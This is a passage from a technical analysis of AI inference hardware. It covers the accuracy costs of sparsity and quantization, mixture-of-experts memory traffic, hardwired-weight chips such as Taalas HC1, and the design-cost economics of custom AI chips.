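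The GSM8K scores make the pruned model look better than it is. Its perplexity on ordinary text is 8.19 in FP8, compared with 6.36 for the original, so its loss is about 14% higher. Some of that gap may come from retraining on different data, but it is much larger than the gaps in 4-bit training, which were mostly 1 to 2%. Perplexity can also miss damage that GSM8K reveals. Qin retrained another pruned copy on only a billion tokens and got almost the same perplexity as Sparse-Llama, but the copy solved half as many GSM8K problems.

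Milder pruning does less harm. Shao and colleagues' small model still scored 51.6% with six of every eight weights kept. GPUs can't speed up this pattern directly, so the researchers rearrange each group of eight into three overlapping groups of four, with two nonzero weights in each. That takes six multiplications instead of eight, which limits the speedup to 1.33 times. They reached that limit for prompt processing with 8-bit integers on an A100, and got 1.18 to 1.19 times in FP8 on an RTX 4090.

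Lee and colleagues instead leave half of each feed-forward layer dense and prune the other half to 2:4. Qwen3-32B then scored 70.8, within a point of the original, and generated text up to 1.2 times as fast on a B200. This is probably the best result so far without retraining. The speedup depends on the batch size, because sparse multiplication can be slower than dense multiplication when there are few tokens.

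### Sparsity or fewer bits

A developer who wants a faster model can usually gain more from a shorter number format than from sparsity. Moving from 16 to 8 bits gives the same theoretical twofold speedup as 2:4 sparsity. Qin found that sparse 16-bit layers took 12 to 35% longer than dense FP8 layers on three GPUs, and had 5 to 16 times the error. Sparsity is worth considering only once the model uses the shortest format the chip supports.

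The two savings don't fully multiply. The indices stay at 2 bits however short the weights are, so for weights of k bits, 2:4 reduces storage by a factor of

$$\frac{2k}{k+2}$$

The table compares sparse weights with dense integers of about the same total size, using Qin's error figures for normally distributed numbers. The sizes exclude the scale factors.

| Bits per kept weight | Bits per original weight | Storage gain from 2:4 | Error with 2:4 | Dense rival | Its error |
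|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 | 1.78× | 36.4% | 8-bit | 0.6% |
| 8 | 5 | 1.6× | 36.4% | 5-bit | 5.5% |
| 6 | 4 | 1.5× | 36.4% | 4-bit | 11.7% |
| 4 | 3 | 1.33× | 37.3% | 3-bit | 27.4% |

Using more bits for the kept weights can't restore the deleted ones, so the error from sparsity hardly changes with precision. The error with dense weights roughly doubles with each bit removed, but it would reach the sparse error only below 3 bits. With 2-bit weights, the indices that locate the kept weights cancel the storage saved by sparsity.

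Some published comparisons leave out the bits needed to store the indices. A table from PyTorch gives Llama 3 8B an average score of 66.8 with 4-bit weights and 2:4 sparsity, and 66.4 with 2-bit weights. It treats the two versions as equally compressed, but by Qin's count, which includes the indices, the sparse version takes about 3.1 bits per weight.

The speedups from sparsity and low precision multiply more fully than the storage savings do, but the total is still less than promised. Adding sparsity to FP8 makes linear layers 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast, depending on the GPU. On a Blackwell workstation GPU, sparse 4-bit layers run nearly 5 times as fast as dense BF16 layers, rather than the promised 8. Combining the two methods can also hurt accuracy more than their separate effects suggest. *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization* (2024) derives an additional error from using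 both. Qin, citing that paper, recommends pruning before rounding.

Adoption of 2:4 sparsity is low mostly because it produces a worse model for a gain of about a quarter, and someone has to repeat the retraining for each new model. The retraining would add little to the original developer's training compute, since 13 billion tokens is less than a thousandth of what Llama 3 8B originally trained on. Red Hat (2024) added fast routines for sparse FP8 to vLLM in December 2024, but vLLM's maintainers removed 2:4 support in March 2026 because few users relied on it.

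### What the newest GPUs promise

For 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's specifications no longer support the factor of 2 that Dally attributes to sparsity in his account of the company's progress. The rates below are in quadrillions of operations per second and come from Nvidia's comparison of Hopper, Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra and from its Rubin specifications.

| | 8-bit dense | 8-bit sparse | 4-bit dense | 4-bit sparse | 4-bit gain from sparsity |
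|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 4 | – | – | – |
| Blackwell | 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 2× |
| Blackwell Ultra | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 1.33× |
| Rubin | 17.5 | – | 35 | 50 | 1.43× |

Rubin's inference rate of 50 is therefore a sparse rate, and the earlier comparison of Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin wrongly listed it as dense. At 4 bits, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell when both rates are dense and 2.5 times as fast when both are sparse, not 5 times.

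Blackwell's sparse 4-bit rate is also hard to use. The chip divides every eight weights into four adjacent pairs and keeps two of the pairs. This removes about 1.5 times as much from normally distributed weights as keeping any two weights in four. After a billion tokens of retraining, Qin's 4-bit model with this pattern solved 13% of GSM8K problems, compared with 46% for the dense 4-bit model.

Rubin returns to 2:4 and applies it while the model runs. Nvidia says the chip compresses attention scores, which measure how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, and uses only the remaining scores in the later steps of attention. Attention scores are a sensible target because they were the part of the model where 2:4 came closest to matching 4-bit formats in Qin's accuracy tests. On older GPUs, pruning them in software took so long that the sparse version ran at about half the dense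 speed. Rubin's hardware could remove that delay.

ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports a broader claim, which Nvidia supported with benchmark results, that sparsity works throughout the model and that most models need no fine-tuning. Qin, however, found that applying 2:4 sparsity to the inputs of linear layers in Llama 3.1 8B roughly doubled its perplexity, from 7.2 to 14.1. Nvidia's adaptive method may choose what to skip more carefully, but others need to test it.

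### Unstructured and activation sparsity

Unstructured sparsity lets the zeros fall anywhere, which preserves accuracy better. *Celty* (2026) puts the usual range for language models at 30 to 70% zeros, while many older GPU routines target graph problems with nearly 99%. *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a workaround that loads the weights in compressed form, restores the zeros on the chip and multiplies as usual. This saves memory traffic but no arithmetic, so it suits text generation.

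With small batches of 16 or 32, sparsity of this kind starts to save time at about 50% zeros. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a routine for the H100 that is faster than dense multiplication at that level, and describes it as the first to achieve this on a GPU with high-bandwidth memory. The threshold is much higher for prompt processing and training, where arithmetic limits speed.

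Grouping the zeros into blocks makes them easier to skip. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) tested layers that combine a small dense part with a matrix that is 95% zeros. These layers ran 1.49 times as fast as an ordinary layer with blocks of 16 × 16 weights, and 2.33 times as fast with blocks of 64 × 64. Larger blocks give the developer less choice about which weights to remove.

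Activation sparsity uses zeros in the data instead of the weights. Older networks often used a function called ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. Most current language models use smoother functions, so software has to set small activations to zero. When a model generates text for one user, the chip doesn't have to read the weights that a zero activation would have multiplied, so if half the activations are zero, the chip skips half of those reads.

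That advantage shrinks quickly when several users share the chip, because the chip can skip a weight only if the matching activation is zero for all of them. If half of each user's activations are zero and the zeros are independent, only 0.4% are zero for all eight users in a group of eight. A 2:4 pattern for activations avoids this problem by skipping arithmetic instead. In Qin's tests, it made layers 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast on long prompts, including the time to prune, but gave little or no gain on the small batches typical of text generation.

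### Mixture-of-experts models

The most successful form of sparsity needs no special circuits. In a mixture-of-experts model, each large feed-forward layer consists of many separate networks, called experts. A small router chooses a few of them for each token and skips the rest. Developers train the model with this routing from the start, so the weights adjust to it. Each expert is made of ordinary dense matrices, which a chip can multiply at full speed.

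Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, one of the models in Nvidia's accuracy tests, has 397 billion weights but uses only 17 billion (4.3%) per token, so it needs about 1/23 as much arithmetic as a dense model of the same size. The real saving is smaller because a dense model with fewer weights could match its quality. In Fuchs and Wentzlaff's terms, the gain comes from the algorithm, and a chip that can't skip zeros benefits just as much as one that can.

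All 397 billion weights still have to be in memory, and different users' tokens need different experts. If each token uses a random share s of the weights, n tokens together use a share of

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

With 32 users and 4.3% of the weights used per token, the chip reads about 75% of the model to generate one token for each user, but uses each weight it reads for fewer than two tokens on average. In a dense model, it would use each weight for all 32. Serving about 750 users together would raise the average to about 32 tokens per weight, but their conversations would take up far more memory.

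Large models also spread their experts over many GPUs, so tokens have to travel to the right chip and back. The bottleneck therefore moves from arithmetic to memory and communication, and Nvidia has adapted its designs. From Blackwell Ultra to Rubin, memory bandwidth rises 2.75-fold, dense 4-bit speed rises 2.3-fold, and the bandwidth between GPUs doubles. Making models even sparser would reduce arithmetic more than memory reads. If Qwen3.5 used half as many weights per token, its arithmetic would halve, but with 32 users the chip would read only about a third less data.

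## Chips built for a single model

Keeping a model's weights on the chip would avoid much of this traffic. Designers have moved toward this in steps, giving up some flexibility each time. The speeds below, from heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, are for a single user of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024.

| Kind of chip | Example | What the customer can still change | Tokens per second per user |
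|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Nvidia H200 | any program | 230 |
| Weights in on-chip memory | Groq | any model that fits | 609 |
| Weights in on-chip memory | Cerebras | any model that fits | 1,936 |
| Fixed transformer dataflow | Etched Sohu | the weights | – |
| Hardwired weights | Taalas HC1 | small adjustments | about 17,000 |

Groq and Cerebras keep the weights in SRAM, close to the arithmetic units that use them, but SRAM takes up a lot of space. Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of SRAM on 46,225 mm². A piece of that chip the size of a large GPU die would hold less than 0.8 gigabytes, about a fifth of what Llama 3.1 8B needs even with 4-bit weights.

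Etched's Sohu also fixes in hardware the sequence of steps in a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. It can load new weights but cannot run a different kind of network. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, put the energy advantage of these inference chips over conventional processors at 4 to 20 times.

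A chip can specialize in language models without being built for a single one. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, describe a chip that OpenAI designed solely for running language models. They benchmarked it in OpenAI's labs and rate it above Nvidia's Blackwell. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* places the chip's design in the same family as Google's TPU.

### How HC1 works

Taalas, a Toronto startup founded in 2023, unveiled its HC1 chip in February 2026. HC1 stores the 8 billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B in mask-programmed read-only memory, whose contents the factory sets in the pattern of the metal wiring. Co-founder Ljubisa Bajic says in The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) that a single transistor can store a 4-bit weight and do the related multiplication.

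Taalas keeps the method secret, but it may rely on 4-bit weights having only 16 possible values. The chip could multiply each input by all 16 values once, then use each weight to select the right product.

HC1 also has SRAM for the data that changes, which is the KV cache and any adapters. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model without altering its original weights. To build a chip for another model, Taalas changes two metal layers and expects to have working cards about two months later. XPU.pub's *Taalas Technology to Boost AMD AI Performance and Efficiency* suggests that the memory may store codes instead of weights. Tables loaded at startup would translate the codes into values, so the same chip could run later versions of its model.

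TSMC makes HC1 on a 6 nm process. The chip has 53 billion transistors on 815 mm², about the largest die that the equipment can print. A card uses about 200 watts, and a server with ten cards uses 2,500 watts. To generate 17,000 tokens per second for one user, a chip that stored its weights in external memory would have to read at least 51 terabytes per second, even at 3 bits per weight, whereas a B200 reads 8.

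### Speed tests and quality

Outside testers have confirmed most of the claimed speed. Heise online reached almost 16,000 tokens per second with Taalas's public chatbot. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* reports 15,000 to 16,000 on typical questions. When asked for a 100-page book, the chatbot produced only an outline, which took 0.064 seconds. CNX Software took its speeds from the chatbot's own display, but a delay that short is hard to fake.

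The quality of the answers is less well documented. Bajic acknowledges in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that combining 3- and 6-bit weights makes the model somewhat worse than on a GPU. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, written by someone who worked on evaluation for Taalas as a contractor, describes the loss as clear. Neither gives test scores. The loss probably isn't inherent in hardwiring, since the ParetoQ team restored nearly all of a model's accuracy at 3 bits by training it further. Taalas's next chip, HC2, will use standard 4-bit formats.

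HC2 should hold about 20 billion weights per chip, so a model with a trillion weights would need about 50 chips. Taalas planned to deploy a large model on HC2 this winter. It has so far only simulated performance for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights. The Kaitchup reports a simulated speed of about 12,000 tokens per second per user.

### HC1 against a busy GPU

SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) repeats Taalas's claim that HC1 is 73 times as fast as an H200 at a tenth of the power. The factor of 73 is 17,000 divided by 230, the two chips' speeds per user. It doesn't account for the much higher total output of a GPU that serves many users at once.

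Qin's tests of Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 are a better baseline because they cover both cases. The table uses the results with 8-bit weights and the GPU's rated power. HC1's power range runs from the power of the card alone to a tenth of the server's power.

| | HC1 | H100, one user | H100, 64 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per user | 17,000 | 198 | 134 |
| Total tokens per second | 17,000 | 198 | 8,556 |
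| Power, watts | 200–250 | 700 | 700 |
| Tokens per joule | 68–85 | 0.28 | 12 |

HC1 does 240 to 300 times as much work per joule as a GPU serving one user. When the GPU serves 64 users, that advantage falls to between 5.6 and 7 times, and HC1's total output is only twice as high. HC1 is still more than 100 times as fast for each user, though, and batching cannot give a GPU that speed.

The HC1 and H100 dies are almost exactly the same size, but HC1 has only two-thirds as many transistors. Based on transistor count alone, HC1's chip specialization return (CSR) relative to the H100 is about 3. Some of that return comes from using fewer bits per weight, which also makes the model worse.

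The H100 could serve more than 64 users, and a B200 has 2.4 times its memory bandwidth for 1.4 times the power, which might reduce HC1's energy advantage to three or four times. But HC1 uses an older process than either GPU. The table is also based on the assumption that HC1 works on one user's token at a time. If it can process several users' tokens at once, each in a different layer of the model, its total output is higher.

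### Turning multiplication into counting

Liu and colleagues worked out in detail how to hardwire a much larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which has about 120 billion 4-bit weights. They have only simulated the design, but unlike Taalas, they explain how the arithmetic works.

The first saving comes from knowing each weight in advance. An ordinary multiplier must handle any two numbers. Multiplying a binary number by 4, however, only shifts its digits two places, which takes wires but no transistors. Multiplying by 3 takes one addition, x + 2x. Of the eight weight sizes in the 4-bit format E2M1, five are zero or a power of two, and the other three (1.5, 3 and 6) need a single addition. A circuit that multiplies by one fixed FP4 value therefore needs 42.5 transistors on average, about a sixth as many as a full FP4 multiplier.

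That isn't enough. With the adders included, each weight would still need more than 200 transistors, and the model would cover 176,000 mm², enough to fill more than 200 of the largest possible chips. Each chip would also need its own expensive set of masks, the stencils used in manufacturing.

The second saving comes from grouping inputs that share a weight value. If several inputs all have the weight a, then

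$$ax_1+ax_2+\dots+ax_n=a\,(x_1+x_2+\dots+x_n)$$

so the chip can add first and multiply once. Each output in gpt-oss-120B depends on 2,880 inputs. The chip sends each input to one of 16 regions, one for each possible weight value, and performs 16 multiplications instead of 2,880.

The inputs arrive one bit at a time, starting with the lowest, so the chip can add them by counting the 1s in each place. Suppose the inputs 5, 3, 6 and 1 all have a weight of 1.5. In binary they are 101, 011, 110 and 001. Three of them have a 1 in the lowest place, two in the middle and two in the highest. Their sum is 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 15, and one multiplication by 1.5 gives 22.5.

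The weights exist only as the routes that wires take from inputs to regions. Liu and colleagues put these wires in the upper metal layers, so every chip has the same transistors underneath. In their test layout, the weights and the arithmetic circuits together took up slightly less area than SRAM would need to store the weights alone. The whole model fits on 16 chips with a total area of 13,232 mm².

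This area is believable. It comes to 0.11 square micrometers per weight, SRAM included, and Taalas's real chip takes 0.10 on an older process.

### The factor of 1,047

Liu and colleagues' simulated system generates 249,960 tokens per second at 6.9 kilowatts, or 36 tokens per joule. They measured 45 tokens per second on an H100 server using 1.3 kilowatts, or 0.035 tokens per joule, so the simulated system generates 1,047 times as many tokens per joule.

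The simulated efficiency is modest compared with that of Taalas's server, if the company's figures are right. Because gpt-oss-120B uses about 5 billion of its weights for each token, 36 tokens per joule means using about 180 billion weights per joule. Taalas's server would use about 540 billion.

The H100 figure of 45 tokens per second is too low, even for a single user. Liu and colleagues don't say how many users it covers, while their simulated system works on up to 216 users' texts at once, at about 1,160 tokens per second each. Generating a token on the H100 means reading 5 billion weights, which take up 5 gigabytes at 8 bits each, and most of the model's weights need fewer bits than that. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so its memory could supply about 670 tokens per second to a single user.

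With 100 users and texts of 2,000 tokens, the H100 would read about 72 gigabytes per step, 64 for the weights and 8 for the KV cache. Reading that much takes 21 milliseconds, which limits the GPU to about 4,700 tokens per second. If the software reached half of that limit, the GPU would produce 1.8 tokens per joule, and the simulated system would be 20 times as efficient. If the software reached the full limit, the simulated system would be 10 times as efficient.

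Two quite different designs are thus roughly 5 to 20 times as energy-efficient as a busy H100. These gains are large, but one or two orders of magnitude smaller than advertised.

### Why long contexts are harder

Both sets of results are for short texts. Taalas tested HC1 with about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and Liu and colleagues assumed 2,000 tokens. Hardwired weights take little time and energy to use, but hardwiring doesn't help with the KV cache, which changes with every token and grows with the text.

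Llama 3.1 8B stores 65,536 numbers for each token. At 8 bits per number, 2,000 tokens take 131 megabytes, which fits in on-chip memory. The longest text the model accepts, about 131,000 tokens, takes 8.6 gigabytes. At the density of the on-chip buffer in Liu and colleagues' design, that much memory would cover about 3,650 mm², more than four times the area of the HC1.

The hardwired system has 5.1 gigabytes of on-chip memory across its 16 chips. gpt-oss-120B stores less per token because half of its layers attend to only the last 128 tokens, but a text of 131,000 tokens still takes 2.4 gigabytes at 8 bits. The on-chip memory could hold the data for two such texts. Any more would go into HBM stacks beside the chips, and reading it back would take the time and energy that hardwiring was supposed to save. The advantage over a GPU is therefore likely to be smaller for AI agents with long histories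 than in either comparison.

### A saving that designers can make once

Hardwired chips are evidence that programmable GPUs are not yet close to the limit. Instructions add only about 11% overhead in a GPU, but keeping the weights changeable adds much more when the chip generates text. Hardwiring the weights removes that second overhead, but this gain can be made only once. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, the hardwired circuits use only 77 of each chip's 308 watts, so even if they used no power, the chip's efficiency would improve by a factor of only 1.33. The rest of the power goes mainly to the on-chip buffer, the connections to HBM and to other chips, and the units that calculate attention.

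Building a chip for a single model also prevents it from benefiting from the kind of progress that has helped AI chips most. GPU owners can adopt a sparser model or a shorter number format as soon as one works well. When Taalas announced HC1, the model it ran was already about 19 months old. Changing two metal layers makes a new chip cheaper to produce, but Network World points out that this doesn't update chips already in use. One analyst quoted in the article recommends treating the chip and the model as a single asset with a short life.

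AMD announced on August 6 that it had agreed to buy Taalas, and it completed the purchase on November 17 (AMD, 2026). Kosmo's *Drei Ingenieure aus Ex-Jugoslawien* gives the price as about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on undisclosed conditions.

AMD plans to use Taalas's technology in systems alongside its own GPUs. XPU.pub describes one possible arrangement, in which GPUs would process prompts and hardwired chips would generate answers. Nvidia is already combining Groq's technology with its GPUs in a similar way. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July that GPUs would keep most of the AI chip market because they can run newly developed models, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Buys Toronto AI Chip Startup Taalas*.

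## What a custom chip costs and how many must be used

A chip that runs only one model has to earn back its design cost from that model's users, whereas a GPU spreads its design cost over everything its buyers run. How specialized a chip can be therefore depends on its non-recurring engineering (NRE) cost and on how many chips share it.

### What the one-time cost pays for

*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) breaks down the one-time engineering cost (NRE) of four custom chips, including a neural-network accelerator. The company pays some engineers to describe the circuits in code and test them, and others to turn that description into a layout of transistors and wires. The layout software cost $20,000 a month per engineer, compared with about $13,000 for the engineer's salary and benefits. The company also licenses ready-made blocks from other firms, such as the circuits that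 connect a chip to its memory, which cost about $0.9 million at 16 nm. NRE also includes the masks, the package, the circuit board and the software.

For the neural-network chip at 16 nm, NRE came to $8.6 million, two-thirds of it for masks. Design was cheap because the chip repeats one small accelerator many times. The estimate also allowed only six months of one person's work for cloud software, which would cover little of what is needed today. Customers who write their own models need compilers and libraries of fast routines, which take large teams years to build.

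Verification and validation, the work of checking that a design does what it should, is the largest single cost, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance*. An error found in finished silicon adds the cost of at least some new masks and a delay of a few months. Intel's Ice Lake server chip took six revisions, and its successor had reached a twelfth version by mid-2022 and still wasn't ready.

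### Why the quoted totals are so high

Most published totals come from one consulting firm, International Business Strategies (IBS). The table lists them with the cost of a mask set, all in millions of dollars. The mask figures combine estimates by Khazraee and colleagues, SemiAnalysis and, for 5 nm, Liu and colleagues, who designed the hardwired version of gpt-oss-120B.

| Node | Mask set | IBS total, 2014 | IBS total, 2018 | IBS total, later |
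|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2.25 | 85 | 51 | 40 |
| 16/14 nm | 5.7 | 310 | 106 | – |
| 7 nm | over 10 | – | – | 217 |
| 5 nm | 30 | – | 542 | 416 |
| 3 nm | 40 | – | – | 590 |
| 2 nm | – | – | – | 725 |

IBS tends to lower its estimates as a node matures. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* notes that the estimate fell at 16/14 nm and suggests that a similar drop would put a 5 nm chip at around $280 million. Part of the drop may reflect real savings, since engineers learn a node's problems and toolmakers automate the fixes. But the early figures were also extrapolations, and many forecasters assumed that every new chip would be as large as the equipment can print.

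Practitioners most dispute the assumption that the company starts with nothing. Shilov's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports that the 2 nm figure includes $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, and that it is for a fairly large chip from a company that owns no earlier designs. Established firms reuse their own circuits and code, and startups license what they can. ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* describes the IBS survey figures for 3, 5 and 7 nm as maximums.

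Where actual spending has been reported, it is lower. SemiAnalysis worked with several startups that built 7 nm chips for $50 million to $75 million including software, a quarter to a third of the IBS figure. The startup Innovium spent about $150 million on its first chip. Semiconductor Engineering still considers the published totals the right order of magnitude for leading-edge designs. That seems fair for a company like Nvidia, which according to Shilov spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more on a new platform, but the totals are a poor guide to the minimum a newcomer could spend.

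### The break-even volume

If the one-time cost is F and each custom chip saves its owner s dollars compared with the alternative, the project breaks even at

$$N=\frac{F}{s}$$

chips. Liu and colleagues estimate $184 million for the first version of their hardwired chips and $44.3 million for a version with new weights. If each chip saves $10,000, the first version breaks even at 18,400 chips and the update at 4,430. (Both totals include some wafers and packaging, so the true NRE is a little lower.)

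The design has 16 different chips, which can share 60 of their 70 mask layers because the weights sit in the upper wiring. Sharing these layers reduces the cost of the masks from $480 million, for 16 full sets at $30 million each, to about $65 million. Changing the weights later would require $37 million in new masks.

A saving of $10,000 takes time to accumulate, and the time is limited. Suppose a chip saves s dollars a year, the model stays useful for L years after its release, and the chips arrive d years after that release. Then

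$$N=\frac{F}{s\,(L-d)}$$

The table assumes a saving of $3,333 a year, or $10,000 over three years. It also assumes that a first version takes 18 months, which *Defying Moore* gives as the typical time from circuit description to working chip, and that a version with new weights takes two months, the time Taalas expects for its own chips.

| Model stays useful for | First version | New weights |
|---|---|---|
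| 3 years | 36,800 chips | 4,700 chips |
| 2 years | 110,400 chips | 7,200 chips |
| 1 year | never | 15,900 chips |

The first version looks worse here than it is, because later models can reuse its base layers. But a company that replaces its model every year needs a large new fleet each time, even for the cheap updates. GPUs don't have to be replaced when the model changes. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it at 3.9 years, and the chip can still run other models after that.

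### How much a hardwired chip saves

The saving per chip is the least certain number in the formula. Liu and colleagues compare eight of their hardwired 16-chip systems with 10,000 H100 GPUs. The hardwired systems produce 4.4 times as much text and cost $186 million over three years, or $275 million with yearly updates, compared with $530 million for the GPUs.

That comparison uses the same 45 tokens per second per GPU that inflated Liu and colleagues' energy figures. If a busy H100 generates 2,350 tokens per second, half of what its memory allows with 100 users, then about 850 GPUs would match the eight systems. At Liu and colleagues' prices, those GPUs would cost $45 million over three years, so at this scale they cost a quarter as much as the eight systems.

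The hardwired design can still cost less than GPUs if more systems are used. Each system replaces about 106 GPUs, which cost $5.6 million to buy and run. If each additional system costs $1 million to make, it saves $4.6 million, and 40 systems repay the $184 million. (If the GPUs reached their full memory limit, it would take about 100 systems.) Forty systems have only 640 chips, far fewer than 18,400, because each chip does the work of six or seven GPUs. But together they would generate around 850 billion tokens a day, and the hard part for a chip this fast is finding that much demand for a single model.

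### When the general-purpose rival slows down

The alternative also improves while a custom chip is in use. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, modeled a buyer who can either get one specialized chip or spend the same money on a series of ever-better CPUs. The specialized chip is the better choice if its initial speed advantage is at least

$$\frac{P_s}{P_u}=\frac{e^{rT}-1}{rT},\qquad T=\frac{m}{2}\left(1+\frac{F}{\kappa N}\right)$$

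P is performance, where s means specialized and u means universal, and r is the logarithm of one plus the CPU's yearly improvement. T is the number of years that a series of CPUs would last if bought for the price of the specialized chip. Thompson and Spanuth assumed that a buyer keeps a CPU for m = 4 years, that designing the specialized chip costs F = $30 million, and that making either chip costs κ = $50. They took the improvement in performance per dollar from US price statistics. The table gives the number of chips needed to break even.

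| Speed advantage | CPUs improving 48% a year (2000–2004) | CPUs improving 8% a year (2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| 100× | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10× | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2× | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

With a market of about 83,000 chips, specialization had to make a program 100 times faster to pay off in the early 2000s, but only twice as fast a decade later. At that volume, the specialized chip costs $411 and a CPU costs $100, including its own share of design costs. For the price of one specialized chip, a buyer could therefore get a series of CPUs covering 16 years. Over that time, CPUs would improve more than 600-fold if they improved by 48% a year, but less than fourfold if they improved by 8% a year.

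Nobody keeps an AI chip for 16 years. If both kinds of chip last four years and the work can be split up, the buyer can get four CPUs at once, so the specialized chip has to be about four times as fast as one CPU in either period. The slowdown in CPU improvement made specialization more attractive, but the exact thresholds don't apply to AI.

Custom chips now also compete with GPUs, which are much harder to beat than a 2013 CPU. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubles about every 2.5 years, or 32% a year, which is closer to the CPU's rate of improvement in its best years than during its slowdown. At that rate, GPUs become 1.5 times as cost-effective during an 18-month design project, so a team that aims to be 1.5 times as cost-effective as the GPUs on sale when it starts will only match those on sale when it finishes.

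Moving software to a specialized chip also costs money. Thompson and Spanuth assume $11 per rewritten line of code. At that rate, a program of 100,000 lines adds about $1 million to the fixed cost, and one the size of Microsoft Office would add about $500 million. This expense also discourages users from leaving a specialized chip, since they would have to rewrite their code again.

### When an older process is cheaper

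A company can reduce a chip's non-recurring engineering (NRE) cost by using an old manufacturing process. Khazraee and colleagues start from the rule of thumb that a custom chip at least breaks even if running the computation on existing hardware costs more than twice the NRE and the chip at least halves that cost. In their estimates, custom chips easily halved the cost, so they looked for ways to trade some efficiency for a lower NRE.

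The table applies their estimates to a neural-network workload that would cost $100 million on Nvidia's K20X, the GPU they used for comparison. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Node | Hardware and running cost | NRE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 nm | 0.57 | 3.26 | 3.83 |
| 28 nm | 0.25 | 4.30 | 4.55 |
| 16 nm | 0.10 | 8.62 | 8.72 |

The 16 nm chip is almost six times as cost-effective to run as the 40 nm chip, but the remaining savings are too small to cover its higher NRE, so it is the most expensive choice. For this application, 40 nm was the cheapest node for workloads of $3 million to $326 million. By the same figures, 28 nm is the best choice up to about $2.9 billion, and 16 nm is the best above that.

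These results depend on comparison with a weak GPU, the K20X, which had no matrix instructions. Even the 40 nm chip was, in theory, 175 times as cost-effective. Most of that advantage disappears against current GPUs. If a custom chip at 16 nm were only three times as good as the best GPU, the same design at 40 nm would be worse than the GPU, and cheaper masks could not make up the difference.

Going back one node is more realistic. *Defying Moore* estimates that a transistor costs only about 4% less at 3 nm than at 5 nm and uses no less power. With a mask set that costs $10 million more, 3 nm would save money only if a company would otherwise spend more than about $260 million on 5 nm silicon, not counting the modest gain in speed. Reusing a design on the next node can also save labor. Khazraee and colleagues estimate that moving the neural-network chip's design forward one node without reworking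 it would raise total costs by only 6% compared with a new design.

### The largest buyers

Even the IBS totals are small for the biggest cloud companies. Google's work on its first TPU followed a 2013 forecast that three minutes of voice search per user per day would force the company to double its data centers. Thompson and Spanuth cite expert estimates that the chip had a fixed cost of tens of millions of dollars, which Google considered well worth paying to avoid the construction.

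Epoch AI counts roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by the five largest designers by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounts for about half, and Google comes second, ahead of Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Google must therefore have shipped at least a quarter of the remaining 10 million or so, which is about 2.5 million chips across all generations. A fixed cost of $725 million spread over 2.5 million chips comes to $290 per chip, while an H100 sold for $34,000 at its release.

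OpenAI has now joined them with its Jalapeño chip. TechInsights reports that TSMC makes it at 3 nm, the node with the $40 million mask sets. OpenAI developed the chip with Broadcom and plans gigawatt-scale data centers (OpenAI, 2026). At one to two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, a gigawatt would power 500,000 to a million chips. A design cost of $725 million would add at most $1,450 to the cost of each. This volume is still only planned, and Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects only a limited number of systems this year.

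A bad design can fail even in a large market. Microsoft has its Maia chips and Meta has its MTIA, but SemiAnalysis mentions that delays had ended chip projects at both companies by 2022. If half of all projects fail, each successful chip has to cover the cost of two designs. Google or Microsoft can afford that, but a startup may not survive its first failure.

### Whether AI makes chips cheaper to design

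Jalapeño is also the most prominent case of AI helping to design an AI chip. OpenAI reports that its own models sped up parts of the work, and that the chip took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. OpenAI believes this is the fastest development of any advanced chip of its kind.

The claim is hard to compare with the usual 18 months, which also include manufacturing and testing the first chips. Shan and colleagues say design work began in mid-2024, two years before OpenAI unveiled the chip, so the nine months evidently exclude a lot of preparation. Broadcom's experience must also have helped. OpenAI has not said how much time AI saved or what the project cost.

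AI could, in principle, greatly reduce design costs. IBS estimates that a 2 nm chip designed without AI tools costs $725 million, of which software and verification make up $468 million. Halving both would lower the total to $491 million and, at $10,000 per chip, reduce the break-even volume from 72,500 chips to 49,100. Some of the saving would be spent on computing, because AI tools encourage engineers to try many more layouts, as Semiconductor Engineering notes. Even if design cost nothing, it would take 3,000 chips to repay a $30 million mask set at 5 nm.

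Releasing a chip sooner may be worth more than the savings on labor. At the rate GPUs improve, a chip that arrives nine months earlier competes with GPUs that are about 19% less cost-effective. For a company that buys hundreds of thousands of chips, this advantage matters far more than a few hundred engineers' salaries.

### Which specializations can pay

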